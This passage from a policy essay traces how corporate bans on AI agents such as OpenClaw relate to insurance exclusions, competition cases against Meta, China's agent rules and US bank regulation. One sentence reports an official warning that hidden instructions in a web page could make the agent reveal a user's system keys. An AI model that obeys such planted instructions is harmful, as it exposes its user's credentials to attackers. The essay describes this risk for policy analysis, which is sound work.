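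The timing of the bans is consistent with copying, but it is the only evidence of copying so far. The restrictions at Kakao, Naver and Karrot became public together, and several large American banks turned against customers' agents within about six weeks. OpenClaw had become famous just before the Korean notices, and Meta had launched its assistant Muse shortly before the banks acted, so the companies in each group could easily have reached the same decision independently. Neither Kakao nor JPMorgan cited another company's ban as a reason for its own. If the companies did copy one another, their bans represent fewer independent judgements than they seem to.

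### Insurance exclusions

Companies can ignore their competitors' example more easily than they can ignore the terms of their insurance. Older policies often did not mention AI, so it was unclear whether they covered losses it caused. According to the law firm Fenwick, insurers are now addressing this in their policies, sometimes by covering AI losses but more often by excluding them.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced a generative AI exclusion that insurers can add to commercial general liability policies, the basic cover for claims that a business has injured someone or damaged their property. The exclusion applies to any machine-learning model that can "create content or responses", including code, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.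 The language model inside an agent fits this definition.

Suppose a maintenance company's AI agent sends a wrong setting to a client's boiler and ruins it. If the company's insurance policy excludes damage caused by AI agents, the insurer can refuse to pay. A company with such a policy has to accept the risk, buy separate cover or keep agents away from boilers. If insurers sold the separate cover only to companies that require human approval for such changes, they would spread a rule that some companies set for themselves to businesses that had never considered one.

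This sequence has only begun. ISO's three AI exclusions are optional for insurers, although Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) notes that the industry relies heavily on ISO's forms. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal (2026) that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them. She expected rapid adoption in most types of insurance. But according to Carrier Management (2026), nobody will know how widely insurers use the exclusions until policies start to come up for renewal.

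The OpenClaw bans cannot have prompted ISO's exclusion, because the first ban came in late January 2026 and the forms already carried a January date. There is also no public example of a company restricting its agents because it had lost insurance cover. The exclusion also does not apply to much of what employers fear. Leaks of confidential data fall mainly under cyber insurance, so an employer with this exclusion in its liability policy could still be insured against them.

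Large customers and auditors can impose conditions in a similar way. A small accounting firm has little choice but to comply if its main client forbids the use of AI agents on the client's files. Such contracts are usually private, so this influence could be common without leaving much public evidence.

### Budgeting apps and Section 1033

The closest precedent for the banks' blocks on agents is a dispute that began with budgeting apps such as Intuit's Mint, which showed people all their accounts in one place. These apps got their account data from data aggregators, many of which used screen scraping, logging in with the customer's own password.

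In 2015, some users of the personal finance site Mint stopped receiving their bank data. *Banks, At Odds With Personal Finance Sites, Disrupt Service*, published by Biz New Orleans, reports that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America said they had temporarily cut or slowed the flow of data on a few occasions. But in a report in the business magazine Comstock's, spokesmen for JPMorgan and Wells Fargo called the disruption unintentional and blamed technical problems. The statements may refer to different incidents, but it is uncertain how much of the disruption was deliberate.

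JPMorgan's next step was certainly deliberate. On 23 November 2015 it notified a few hundred thousand customers who used desktop programs such as Quicken. If they didn't sign in to the bank's website and follow some instructions by 15 February, the programs would lose access to their accounts until they did (Rudegeair, 2015, *J.P. Morgan May Unplug Some Customers’ Access to Account Data*).

The banks worried about outside companies storing their customers' passwords, and they had trouble telling who was logging in. Rob Morgan of the American Bankers Association said a bank could often see that a login came from a computer but not whether it was "a benign computer" or a malicious one (American Banker's *Cordray reignites bank-fintech fight after comments on data sharing*). Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, objected to how much data the apps collected. The companies behind the apps wanted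 banks to honor customers' permission to share data, because the apps had little to offer without it.

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives consumers a right to information about their own accounts, but by October 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had not yet written the detailed rule. That month its director, Richard Cordray, said he was "gravely concerned" by reports that some institutions wanted to limit or even shut off access, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Cordray* (2016).

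The CFPB opened an inquiry the following month and published its questions on 22 November in a *Request for Information Regarding Consumer Access to Financial Records* (2016). At a public hearing on the subject, Cordray said one of his concerns was that some institutions had "threatened to cut off the flow of information" to websites and apps (*Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Richard Cordray*).

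The final rule came eight years later, on 22 October 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data*, it applied to banks and other deposit-takers with at least $850 million in assets and to certain other companies. They had to give consumers, and any third party a consumer authorised, 24 months of transactions, the account's terms and personal account information in electronic form, free of charge.

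The law thus came to protect the access that the blocks had interrupted. The banks got part of what they wanted, because the rule called for a dedicated connection that outside companies could use without the customer's password. The rule was about data, and it did not require a bank to let an outsider log in and move money, which JPMorgan now refuses to let AI agents do.

Cordray's remarks are strong evidence that the blocks helped cause the inquiry, but weaker evidence that they helped cause the rule. Section 1033 was already law and needed a rule to put it into practice, so the CFPB might have written one even if Mint had never lost access to its data. In the eight years between the inquiry and the rule, the CFPB's leadership changed several times and the number of financial apps grew. The blocks were probably one of several causes of the rule.

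The CFPB's Section 1033 rule has never taken full effect. An industry group sued within hours of its release, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Section 1033 Rule on Personal Financial Data Rights* (2024). Under new leadership, the CFPB reopened the rule in August 2025 with the notice *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025). On 29 October, a federal court in Kentucky suspended the compliance dates, according to the CFPB's page *Personal financial data rights*. The first deadline passed on 1 April 2026, and Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026) describes the rule as existing "on paper, but not in practice".

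In August 2026 the CFPB sent a proposed replacement for its 2024 open banking rule to the White House for review, but the text was not yet public (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB sends new Section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review*, 2026). A proposal has to go through public comment before it can become final, so the status of the 2024 rule was very probably still unresolved at the end of the year. PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* reports that the CFPB had been considering letting banks charge for data requests after a certain number of free ones. Experts expected either the banks or the apps to sue over the fees, whatever the CFPB decided (Berry, *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, 2026).

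The rewrite could also affect AI agents. Section 1033 lets a consumer's "agents, trustees, or representatives" request data, using "agents" in the legal sense of people who act for someone else. The 2024 rule read "representatives" broadly enough to include any third party the consumer had authorised. According to Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration* (2025), bank groups want a narrower meaning, and the firm expects the definition to matter a great deal for payments by AI agents. If the banks succeed, the company behind an AI agent might have no right to a customer's data even with the customer's permission.

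Meanwhile, banks have kept fighting aggregators' use of customers' passwords. By November 2025, Wells Fargo and PNC had told the aggregator Trustly to stop screen scraping, according to American Banker's *On the day of a would-be deadline, open banking is in flux*. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* think the new blocks on AI agents could also end in court. If regulators take as long as they did with budgeting apps, a rule prompted by those blocks would arrive in the mid-2030s.

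### WhatsApp's exclusion of chatbots

Competition authorities acted much faster against Meta. On 15 October 2025 the company changed its terms for businesses that connect their systems to WhatsApp, barring outside makers of general-purpose AI assistants and leaving Meta AI as the only such assistant on the app. The excluded products were mostly chatbots, and Meta was refusing their makers rather than agents that log in with customers' passwords. The dispute still resembles the ones involving Citi and Amazon, because a company kept competitors' AI out and allowed its own.

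Norton Rose Fulbright's *Global convergence on the use of interim measures in competition law* describes a surge of complaints from chatbot makers about Meta's new terms. Italy's competition authority issued a temporary order against Meta on 24 December 2025, and Meta responded by letting the chatbots back in for a fee. In Brazil, two chatbot companies, Luzia and Zapia, complained to the competition authority, CADE, which suspended the terms in January 2026. A court blocked the suspension on 22 January, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal District Court suspended Administrative Council for Economic Defense preventive measure* (2026), but CADE's tribunal unanimously upheld CADE's order on 4 March.

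The European Commission opened its investigation of Meta in December 2025. On 9 June 2026 it gave Meta five working days to restore free access to WhatsApp on the old terms while the case continues (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). Meta could be fined up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys.

Cause and effect are much clearer here than in the insurance example, because chatbot makers complained about a specific change and the authorities ordered Meta to undo it. Norton Rose Fulbright adds that competition authorities already considered AI a priority and that the Commission had been criticized for rarely using temporary orders. Meta's ban therefore gave the authorities a suitable case at a convenient time. They also paid attention to one another, since CADE noted that its decision was in line with the Italian and European investigations.

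Meta argued in Brazil that chatbots could overload WhatsApp's systems, but CADE's tribunal found that excluding them entirely was disproportionate. The European Commission also rejected the argument that technical pressure justified shutting the chatbots out, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. A bank that cites security to defend blocking AI agents might have to explain to a competition authority why spending limits or separate logins would not be enough.

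However, the European case depends on Meta's dominant position. In the Commission's provisional view, WhatsApp has dominated messaging in Europe since at least January 2023. JPMorgan is the largest American bank but competes with thousands of others, and a customer who dislikes its policy can move to one of them. It would be hard to bring the same case against a single bank, although an agreement among banks to refuse agents might be easier to challenge.

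Meta's fee caused a second dispute. In April CADE upheld a daily fine of 250,000 reais because charging for the chatbots' messages breached its order. The Commission's provisional view was that Meta's European fee amounted to a ban in practice. Meta replied that the Commission was letting "some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free, as Chan (2026) reports in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*. The fight over bank data also moved on to fees. A regulator that orders a company to give outsiders access may soon have to decide what the company can charge them.

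These orders are temporary and bind only Meta. The Commission has not yet decided whether the company broke the law, and Meta appealed in August, according to its law firm, Slaughter and May (2026). The authorities used existing competition law, so the dispute has not produced any new rules on AI.

### When officials adopt an industry's practice

A common practice can become a legal duty without a new statute. In negligence cases, American courts treat common practice in an industry as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof. If most banks required a person to approve payments made by their AI agents, a bank that didn't would have a harder time defending itself after a loss.

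The dispute over bank data includes a clear example of a regulator adopting private practice. Banks and technology companies had worked through an industry group, Financial Data Exchange (FDX), on a common technical standard for sharing account data. In January 2025 the CFPB recognised FDX as the first standard-setting body under its new rule, according to Reg Report's *Bureau eyes new proposal on ‘open banking’* (2025). The causal link is clear because the CFPB gave FDX its official role by name. But the practice it endorsed was a way to give outsiders safe access to data. Once companies begin to make exceptions to a ban, officials can more easily adopt the conditions for those exceptions than the ban itself. The nearest equivalent for agents so far is IMDA's non-binding case study on OpenClaw.

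Private rules can also be based on public ones. Verisk, which owns ISO, based the definition of generative AI in its exclusions on definitions from government sources and the association of American insurance regulators, according to Independent Agent. If a state later passed a law with similar wording, that would not show that legislators had copied the insurers.

### Restraint that forestalls a law

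*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) explains how companies can prevent a law by restraining themselves first. In the model, people campaign for a law only if they would gain more from it than the campaign costs.

Suppose a strict law is worth $10 million to the public and campaigning for it costs $6 million. The public would gain $4 million, so it campaigns. If companies first make changes worth $5 million to the public, the law would add only another $5 million, which is less than the campaign costs, so the public doesn't campaign. The companies avoid the strict law, and the public gains $5 million instead of $4 million.

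Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested part of this theory with data on toxic chemical releases in American states. Releases fell faster where conservation groups had more members, which suggests that companies restrain themselves when regulation seems more likely. It is much harder to show that a law would have passed without that restraint.

Companies can forestall a law only if they give potential campaigners some of what they want. A hospital that keeps agents away from medical records might satisfy patients who worry about leaks. But a bank that blocks all outside agents offers nothing to a customer who wants one to pay the bills, and might even lead that customer to support a law requiring banks to give agents access. Robinhood gives agents a separate account with spending limits, which seems more likely to satisfy such customers.

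Opponents of the Section 1033 rule say private arrangements have already made it unnecessary. *1033 Error* (2025), a paper from the American policy group SPPI, argues that "the market already works" and that voluntary standards are still developing. JPMorgan did reach data-sharing agreements with Intuit in 2017 and Plaid in 2018, but the CFPB issued its rule anyway.

Private agreements became more important again after the court suspended the deadlines. PYMNTS's *Data Aggregators Push Secure Access as Rule 1033 Rewrite Looms* attributes the uncertainty over the rule to the lawsuit and to the CFPB's reconsideration and limited resources. None of these is evidence that customers had stopped wanting a legal right to their data. In March 2026 New York legislators introduced two bills to create a state version of that right, and both were still in committee in June, according to Consumer Finance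 Monitor's *Open banking regulation in 2026* (2026).

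## What governments have done about agents

On 5 February 2026, China's industry ministry warned that OpenClaw could expose its users to cyberattacks and data leaks. Massive and Valere had restricted the program in the last week of January, and the restrictions at Kakao, Naver and Karrot became public three days after the warning. All of this happened within about two weeks, so it is hard to tell from the dates alone who influenced whom.

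The table sets company restrictions beside official acts. Where an act became known only through the press, the date is that of the report.

| Date | Companies | Governments and public bodies |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | | A South Korean financial security agency reports on threats from agents |
| 1 December 2025 | Gartner advises its clients to block AI browsers | |
| January 2026 | Massive warns staff about OpenClaw; Valere bans it | Singapore publishes a governance framework for agents |
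| 5 February | | China's industry ministry warns about OpenClaw |
| 8 February | Restrictions at Kakao, Naver and Karrot | |
| 25 February | | Thailand's cyber emergency team publishes a notice on OpenClaw |
| 10–11 March | | China's cyber emergency team issues an alert; Chinese state bodies restrict OpenClaw; a ministry database publishes safety advice |
| 17 March | | China's Ministry of State Security publishes a safety manual |
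| 8 May | | China issues its first policy framework for agents |
| 28 May | | Singapore's cyber agency publishes an advisory on OpenClaw |
| 1 July | | A Chinese standards committee issues a security guide for organisations that use agents |
| 10 July | Alibaba's ban on Claude Code takes effect | |
| 13 October | JPMorgan says it is blocking customers' agents | Banking regulators are stepping up their work on AI |
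| October–November | Other banks block agents or make customers answer for them | |
| 7–8 December | | US regulators examine the banks' liability terms |

### China's warning in February

The ministry had found people running OpenClaw with inadequate security settings, according to StratNews Global's *China Flags OpenClaw's Security Risks*. It urged organisations to check whether their installations were reachable from the internet, verify users' identities and control access, but it did not ban the program.

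This advice fits the exposed control panels that Censys had counted a few days earlier. More installations were coming online because Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had begun renting out servers to run OpenClaw. On 2 February the security company Wiz had disclosed that a flaw in Moltbook, the social network for OpenClaw agents, exposed private data on thousands of people.

The ministry was probably not following Massive or Valere, since WIRED reported their restrictions only later in the month. All three were probably reacting to the program's sudden popularity and poor security.

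The ministry's warning is harder to rule out as an influence on the Korean companies. Their notices were "recent" on 8 February, which could mean the day before or the week before. Digital Watch's *OpenClaw faces rising security pushback in South Korea* mentions the Chinese warning in its account of the Korean restrictions but doesn't connect the two. Kakao said it acted to protect its information.

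Some coverage attributed the companies' decisions to their country. The headline of Open Source For You's *China And South Korea Restrict OpenClaw Over Data And Cyber Risks* suggests that both governments imposed restrictions, but the article describes no official bans as of early February. All the South Korean restrictions it reports came from Kakao, Naver and Karrot, and the Chinese ministry "stopped short of a ban".

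### The March notices to Chinese state bodies

China's restrictions became stricter about five weeks later. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reported on 11 March that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices in the preceding days warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices.

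The notices varied. According to Bloomberg's report, as published in Taipei Times, several told recipients to inform their superiors if they had already installed the program, so that it could be checked and possibly removed. Some barred certain employees at state-run banks and some agencies from installing it on office computers, or on personal phones that used the company's network. Others only required approval before use.

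Reuters had two sources of its own, whose accounts also differed. One said regulators had told staff at state-owned companies not to deploy OpenClaw, in some cases even on personal devices. The other, who worked at a government agency, said the agency had advised staff against installing it but had not banned it.

All these sources were anonymous, and the industry ministry and the regulator of state-owned companies did not immediately comment. There is little doubt that the notices existed, since two news agencies reported them separately, but it is much less certain how many were bans. The Tom's Hardware headline, *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*, is therefore too simple, and the article itself describes a warning.

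When a government tells its own staff what they can install, it is acting as an employer, much as Kakao did with its staff ban. It can enforce the order through managers and IT departments without passing a law. General regulation also has to reach people who don't work for the government. The owner of a private bakery in Chengdu, for example, could have installed OpenClaw on the shop's computer the day after the notices went out without violating any of them.

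The Chinese state is an unusually large employer and controls the largest banks, so its rules for its own organisations can affect much of an industry. These rules don't cover private competitors or the banks' customers. But according to a single Bloomberg source, one ban extended to the families of military personnel, which would mean the state was restricting people it did not employ.

China's own authorities had been issuing warnings since early February and published another in the same week as the notices. This is a simpler explanation for the notices than imitation of foreign companies. Chinese officials could still have learned from those companies, since private employers had restricted OpenClaw about six weeks before the notices and the Korean cases had been public for a month.

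### Local support for OpenClaw

While central authorities were warning state bodies about OpenClaw, several local governments were paying companies to build on it. Caixin's *Business Brief (March 11)* (2026) reports that the local incentives came before the national alert of 10 March. Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, was consulting on a draft policy that would give developers of OpenClaw applications up to 2 million yuan (about $289,000). Reuters describes some of the local subsidies as "million-dollar", so other places may have offered more.

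Public bodies in Shenzhen were also using the program or teaching people to use it. A research centre under the city's health commission held a training session that thousands attended. The district of Futian had used OpenClaw to create an agent for civil servants' work. Officials elsewhere had to report OpenClaw agents to their superiors. Reuters could not establish whether the notices would end projects like those in Shenzhen.

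Ordinary users were just as keen. Fortune reported that nearly 1,000 people, including students and retirees, lined up outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen on a Friday afternoon in March to have the company's engineers install OpenClaw on their laptops. On 11 March, the day of Bloomberg's report, people were queuing at Baidu's headquarters in Beijing for the same service.

Chinese AI and technology shares fell after news of the notices, perhaps because investors expected wider restrictions. None followed in the next few months, and national policy continued to favour agents. In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, had set a target of more than 70% adoption of agents, new smart devices and similar applications by 2027.

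The two policies are compatible, because a central government can want private companies to sell agents and still keep a new, insecure one away from tax files and bank records. Employers such as Kakao similarly restricted OpenClaw on their own networks while continuing to promote AI products.

### Safety advice from Chinese agencies

China's national cyber emergency team issued the alert of 10 March, calling OpenClaw's default settings "extremely fragile" (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw*). The team also warned that hidden instructions in a web page could make the agent reveal the system keys on a user's device. It recommended stronger network controls, care over the source of add-ons, and prompt updates, which are all measures for people who continue to use the program.

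A day later, the industry ministry's vulnerability database published "six dos and six don'ts", according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026). The dos included running the latest official version, keeping it off the open internet as far as possible and giving it only the permissions it needs. The don'ts included installing third-party copies, deploying the program from an administrator account, adding skills that ask for passwords and turning off the logs.

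The database also listed chat apps as a danger, since connecting one to OpenClaw could give the agent too much power to read, change and delete files. People normally give OpenClaw its instructions through apps such as WhatsApp, so an employer that disconnected every chat app would make the agent safer but lose much of what made it popular.

Tom's Hardware calls the "don'ts" prohibited practices, while Caixin describes the document as recommendations. Caixin's description fits private users better, since neither article mentions a penalty.

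Agent providers and cybersecurity firms helped prepare the database's advice, so it probably reflects what they already knew about running the program safely. This is evidence that private expertise influenced an official text, but not that private bans did. Companies that sell agents also had an obvious interest in advice on safer use.

The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, published a user manual on 17 March. MLex's *China warns users of risks from 'OpenClaw' AI agent, urges tighter controls* (2026) lists device takeover, data theft and manipulation among the dangers the manual covers. It was at least the fourth warning or set of advice from a national body in less than six weeks. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a consultancy, told Bloomberg that Chinese regulators usually respond to new technologies extraordinarily fast, but that adoption of agents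 was "still outpacing them".

### China's rules for agents in general

On 8 May, China's internet regulator (the Cyberspace Administration), its economic planning agency (the National Development and Reform Commission) and its industry ministry issued guidelines covering AI agents as a whole. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that the guidelines identify 19 uses for agents, in areas from scientific research to public services.

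The part of China's framework most relevant to autonomy divides decisions into three groups: those only the user can make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent can make by itself. According to Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, which includes a translation, users must also keep the right to know what the agent decides and the final say over it, and the agent must not go beyond what the user authorised.

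A company might let an agent sort supplier invoices by itself, require a clerk to authorise each payment, and reserve the choice of new suppliers for a manager. The document calls for clear boundaries but does not specify how much control people should keep over actions such as making a payment or deleting a file, so a company could not use it to settle an argument about its own agent.

The document also divides agents by risk. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the Cyberspace Administration and the responsible regulator are to decide which uses to permit. They can require companies to register an agent, have it tested or recall it. For lower-risk uses, the authorities will rely more on companies' self-assessments, reporting, and rules set by platforms and industry groups.

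The document gives two examples of lower-risk uses, office work and daily entertainment. Two months earlier, state bodies had been keeping OpenClaw off office computers, so the Chinese state was stricter as an employer than it planned to be as a regulator. There is a case for this difference, because an office agent at a state bank can reach much more sensitive data than one at a small private firm.

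The document has limited binding force for now. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes it as a set of "high-level opinions". The document sets out what authorities should develop, and companies will have specific duties once those authorities write the detailed requirements. Geopolitechs sums up the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way".

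Chinese policy on agents was under way before any company banned OpenClaw. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official presented the Implementation Opinions as a way of carrying out the State Council's plan of August 2025, which predates OpenClaw by three months. The official also cited the rapid spread of phone assistants and cloud-based agents, along with the risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control.

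OpenClaw may still have affected the timing. *为何要给“会干活的AI”立规矩*, a commentary on the Chinese news site Huanqiu, links the timing of the rules to the wide use of OpenClaw and similar agents in 2026. It also mentions the danger that someone could induce an agent to launch a cyberattack. This is a commentator's explanation, but it fits the burst of official warnings in March.

### From OpenClaw to a mandatory standard

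On 31 March, China's national committee on cybersecurity standards published more detailed requirements in a draft guide on deploying and using "openclaw-type intelligent agents", according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity standard practice guidelines for deployment and use of openclaw-type intelligent agents* (2026). The public had until 15 April to comment.

The committee issued the guide on 1 July. By then its title referred to intelligent agents in general, as Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* (2026) shows. It addresses organisations that deploy or use agents, so it is the closest Chinese equivalent to a company's internal policy. Guides of this type are recommendations.

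A second draft followed on 29 July, covering how agents interact with each other and with outside tools. It recommends safeguards such as identity authentication, access control and secure communication (MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026)). The draft addresses companies that provide agents, which can more easily give an agent its own credentials than the customer can.

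The committee's work may eventually produce a binding rule. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* reports that the authorities had recently approved a project to develop a mandatory national standard. If they complete it, China will have gone from warning about one program to setting a binding standard for agents. Each step so far has followed from an earlier official step, and none required a company to ban anything.

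Chinese officials seem to have watched private companies in one related case. In December 2025, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, put an agent into a phone sold under the name of its Doubao assistant. A writer for Lawfare who visited Beijing just after the release heard from industry contacts that regulators were observing the phone in use before deciding how to intervene. The writer suggests they may have wanted a test case. The account is second-hand, and it concerns the use of an agent, from which a regulator can learn more than from a ban.

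### South Korea

The Financial Security Institute, a South Korean agency that works on cybersecurity for the financial industry, published a report on the dangers of agents in June 2025, well before the country's companies acted. The report covered the hijacking of an agent's functions and the contamination of the tools it uses, according to MLex's *Cyberthreats posed by agentic AI highlighted by South Korean agency* (2025).

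OpenClaw did not exist when the report was published, and Kakao, Naver and Karrot are technology companies outside its main audience. The report shows that officials knew of the danger eight months before the bans, but there is no sign that the three companies relied on the report.

There is little evidence of an official Korean response to OpenClaw in February. The OECD monitor's machine-written entry on the Korean bans mentions "both corporate and governmental warnings" without identifying the government. The phrase may well refer to the Chinese government, since other articles on the Korean bans also described the Chinese ministry's warning.

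The Korean government's larger effort, in the spring, had a different cause. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos had raised fears that attackers could use AI to find weaknesses in software. In April the government asked the security chiefs of about 30,000 companies to strengthen their defences, and on 30 April it distributed guidelines on responding to AI-based attacks (DigitalToday). The Korea Internet & Security Agency also used AI to break into a consenting company's service, obtaining an account by bypassing the website's login check.

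These guidelines protect companies from outsiders who use AI. Better defences against hackers would only partly solve the separate problem of an employee who connects OpenClaw to a work mailbox. When the security group of the country's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Committee met to discuss Mythos, the committee also cited the spread of AI agents as one reason to review existing security systems, DigitalToday reports.

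Korean companies restricted staff use of OpenClaw before the government acted on AI-assisted hacking. The official explanations do not connect the two.

Digital Watch suggests that the prospect of regulation might have influenced the bans. It cites industry figures who argue that the companies were acting pre-emptively to reduce "regulatory and operational risks". If so, Kakao's ban was partly a response to rules it expected, and it would be a mistake to treat the ban as the cause of a later rule. The industry figures are unnamed, though, and their specific worry was that internal material might end up in the training data of outside AI models. Existing data protection and trade secret law would already give a company reason to prevent that.

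### Singapore, Thailand and Hong Kong

Singapore's IMDA published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026, the same month as the first company restrictions on OpenClaw. Such frameworks take months to prepare, so it cannot have been a response to those restrictions. HKU's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) calls the framework a bottom-up approach, in contrast to China's top-down list of priority uses.

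In May IMDA added its case study on OpenClaw, which draws partly on companies' experience. On 28 May the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) directed readers to that case study. The advisory credits agents with "real productivity benefits" before describing the risks. Neither the case study nor the advisory is binding.

Officials in Singapore first set out general principles for agents, and then used companies' experience to apply them to one product.

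Other authorities in the region issued warnings. ThaiCERT's *OpenClaw* (2026), a notice from Thailand's cyber emergency team, appeared on 25 February, after the Chinese ministry's warning and the Korean bans. According to CUHK, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner published a statement on OpenClaw and similar tools, pointing to the extensive permissions they may request. By then the program was famous and its flaws were public, so neither authority needed another government or a company to alert it to them.

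### Early work in the United States, Britain and the EU

Western authorities had also begun work on agents before most of the bans. In December 2025, CISA and partner agencies abroad published voluntary guidance on using AI in industrial control systems. The following month, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public for information on how to secure AI agents. The request imposed no duties, but it shows that NIST considered agents a security problem before most people had heard of OpenClaw.

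Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a review in January 2026 of how AI could change retail finance, including through agents that act for consumers. The review asked for views and set no rules. It began months before the press reported precautionary bans on customers' agents at HSBC, Barclays and other British banks.

The EU had the only binding law of general scope among these, the AI Act of 2024. It requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as some of those used in hiring or lending. It has no separate category for agents, and an agent that sorts an employee's email would usually fall outside the high-risk class. Legislators agreed on the Act more than a year before OpenClaw's release, so bans on the program could not have influenced it.

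### Legal force and the part companies played

| Measure | Binding? | What it asks for | Companies' part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese notices, March 2026 | On staff, where the notice was a ban | No installation, or approval first | Not known |
| Chinese "dos and don'ts", March 2026 | No | Official version, few permissions, logs kept on | Agent providers and security firms helped prepare it |
| Chinese policy framework, May 2026 | Mainly a direction to authorities | Limits on what agents decide; stricter control of sensitive uses | Encourages large companies and industry groups to write their own rules |
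| Singapore's case study, May 2026 | No | Human approval of serious actions; distance from critical systems | Draws on experience at Grab, Microsoft and Tencent |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Yes | Human oversight of high-risk systems | Predates the bans |

Officials who explained these measures pointed to insecure settings, data leaks and unauthorised actions. No known official speech or consultation paper cites a company's ban on agents as a reason for acting. In the dispute over budgeting apps, by contrast, the head of the CFPB openly cited banks' threats to cut off data when the bureau began its inquiry.

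Officials' silence about the corporate bans is only moderate evidence that the bans didn't influence them. Officials may read about a ban at Kakao and take the danger more seriously without mentioning it, and the Chinese notices were private memos, so nobody outside has seen their full reasoning. But the flaws in OpenClaw were public, and officials could learn more from those than from a company's decision to ban the program.

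The Chinese framework leaves room for private rules to become influential later. It encourages industry associations and major companies to agree on rules for agents, and calls for platforms to set out the rights and responsibilities of both sides in fair user agreements. A restriction that Alibaba or Tencent adopts for its own agents could therefore become an industry rule with official encouragement.

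### US regulators and the banks' liability terms

American banks had little federal guidance on agents when they began refusing customers' agents in October 2026. According to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026), the federal banking agencies had left agents out of their guidance that year. State attorneys general wanted Congress to take the opposite approach. The banks' restrictions may have partly filled the gap in federal guidance.

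Banking regulators were nevertheless stepping up efforts to contain AI risks, according to six sources cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). The report appeared on 13 October, the day Jamie Dimon announced JPMorgan's block. Six people already knew about the regulators' efforts, so these must have begun before Dimon's announcement and were not a response to it.

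The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, were asking how banks developed, managed and monitored their AI systems. *Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes scrutiny of AI agents, cybersecurity safeguards and banks' ability to recover from serious disruptions. Banking Exchange calls this information-gathering. The questions concerned AI that banks run themselves, while JPMorgan was refusing customers' agents, so they do not show that regulators caused the block.

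The banks and their regulators may both have been reacting to the same rapid improvement in agents. Regulators privately welcomed the banks' restrictions once they were in place, which suggests that regulators agreed with the restrictions but does not suggest that they ordered them.

The order of events is clearer for liability. Barmann (2026) reported in *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts* that by 22 October banks were rewriting their terms of service because of customers' agents. In November several of them warned customers that they could have to pay for an agent's mistakes, a change that Michelle (2026) reported to a general audience in *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes*.

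Officials responded within weeks. On 7 December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining whether banks were unfairly trying to hold customers responsible. PYMNTS published *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) the next day. In this case officials followed the companies, because they were examining terms that banks had already written.

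However, they were asking whether the banks' practice was unfair rather than adopting it, so any resulting rule may well forbid what the banks did. Disputes of this kind led authorities in Brazil and Europe to order Meta to readmit rival chatbots to WhatsApp, but the American scrutiny had produced no order by early December.

The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents large retail banks, had already pointed out in a paper on agents that the federal limits on customers' losses "may not apply when agents are involved". Lawmakers had heard similar doubts. In an exchange published by the Office of Rep. Bill Foster, a speaker asked whether Congress should address payments that go wrong because "an agent has done something unauthorized".

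A regulator could object to the liability terms and still let banks refuse agents. If California made Citi drop its claim that a customer must bear the loss when hackers steal a password from an agent's operator, Citi could avoid such losses by blocking more agents. A rule that protected customers from an agent's failures might therefore leave them with fewer agents to choose from, unless regulators also gave customers a right to use one. The unfinished rule under Section 1033 was supposed to provide such a right for account data, but it never covered payments.

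## How much a ban tells an outside observer

No official is known to have cited a company's ban on agents as a reason for a rule, but a ban could still help an observer guess where rules will come next, because managers sometimes learn of a danger before regulators do. How strongly a ban suggests danger depends on how much more likely the company was to impose it if agents are dangerous than if they are not. If the company would have banned them either way, the ban is not evidence of danger.

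### Four tests

A ban is better early evidence if the company acted before officials did. A Chinese state bank that removed OpenClaw in March 2026 because of a government notice was following an order, so an observer would have learned more from the notice than from the ban.

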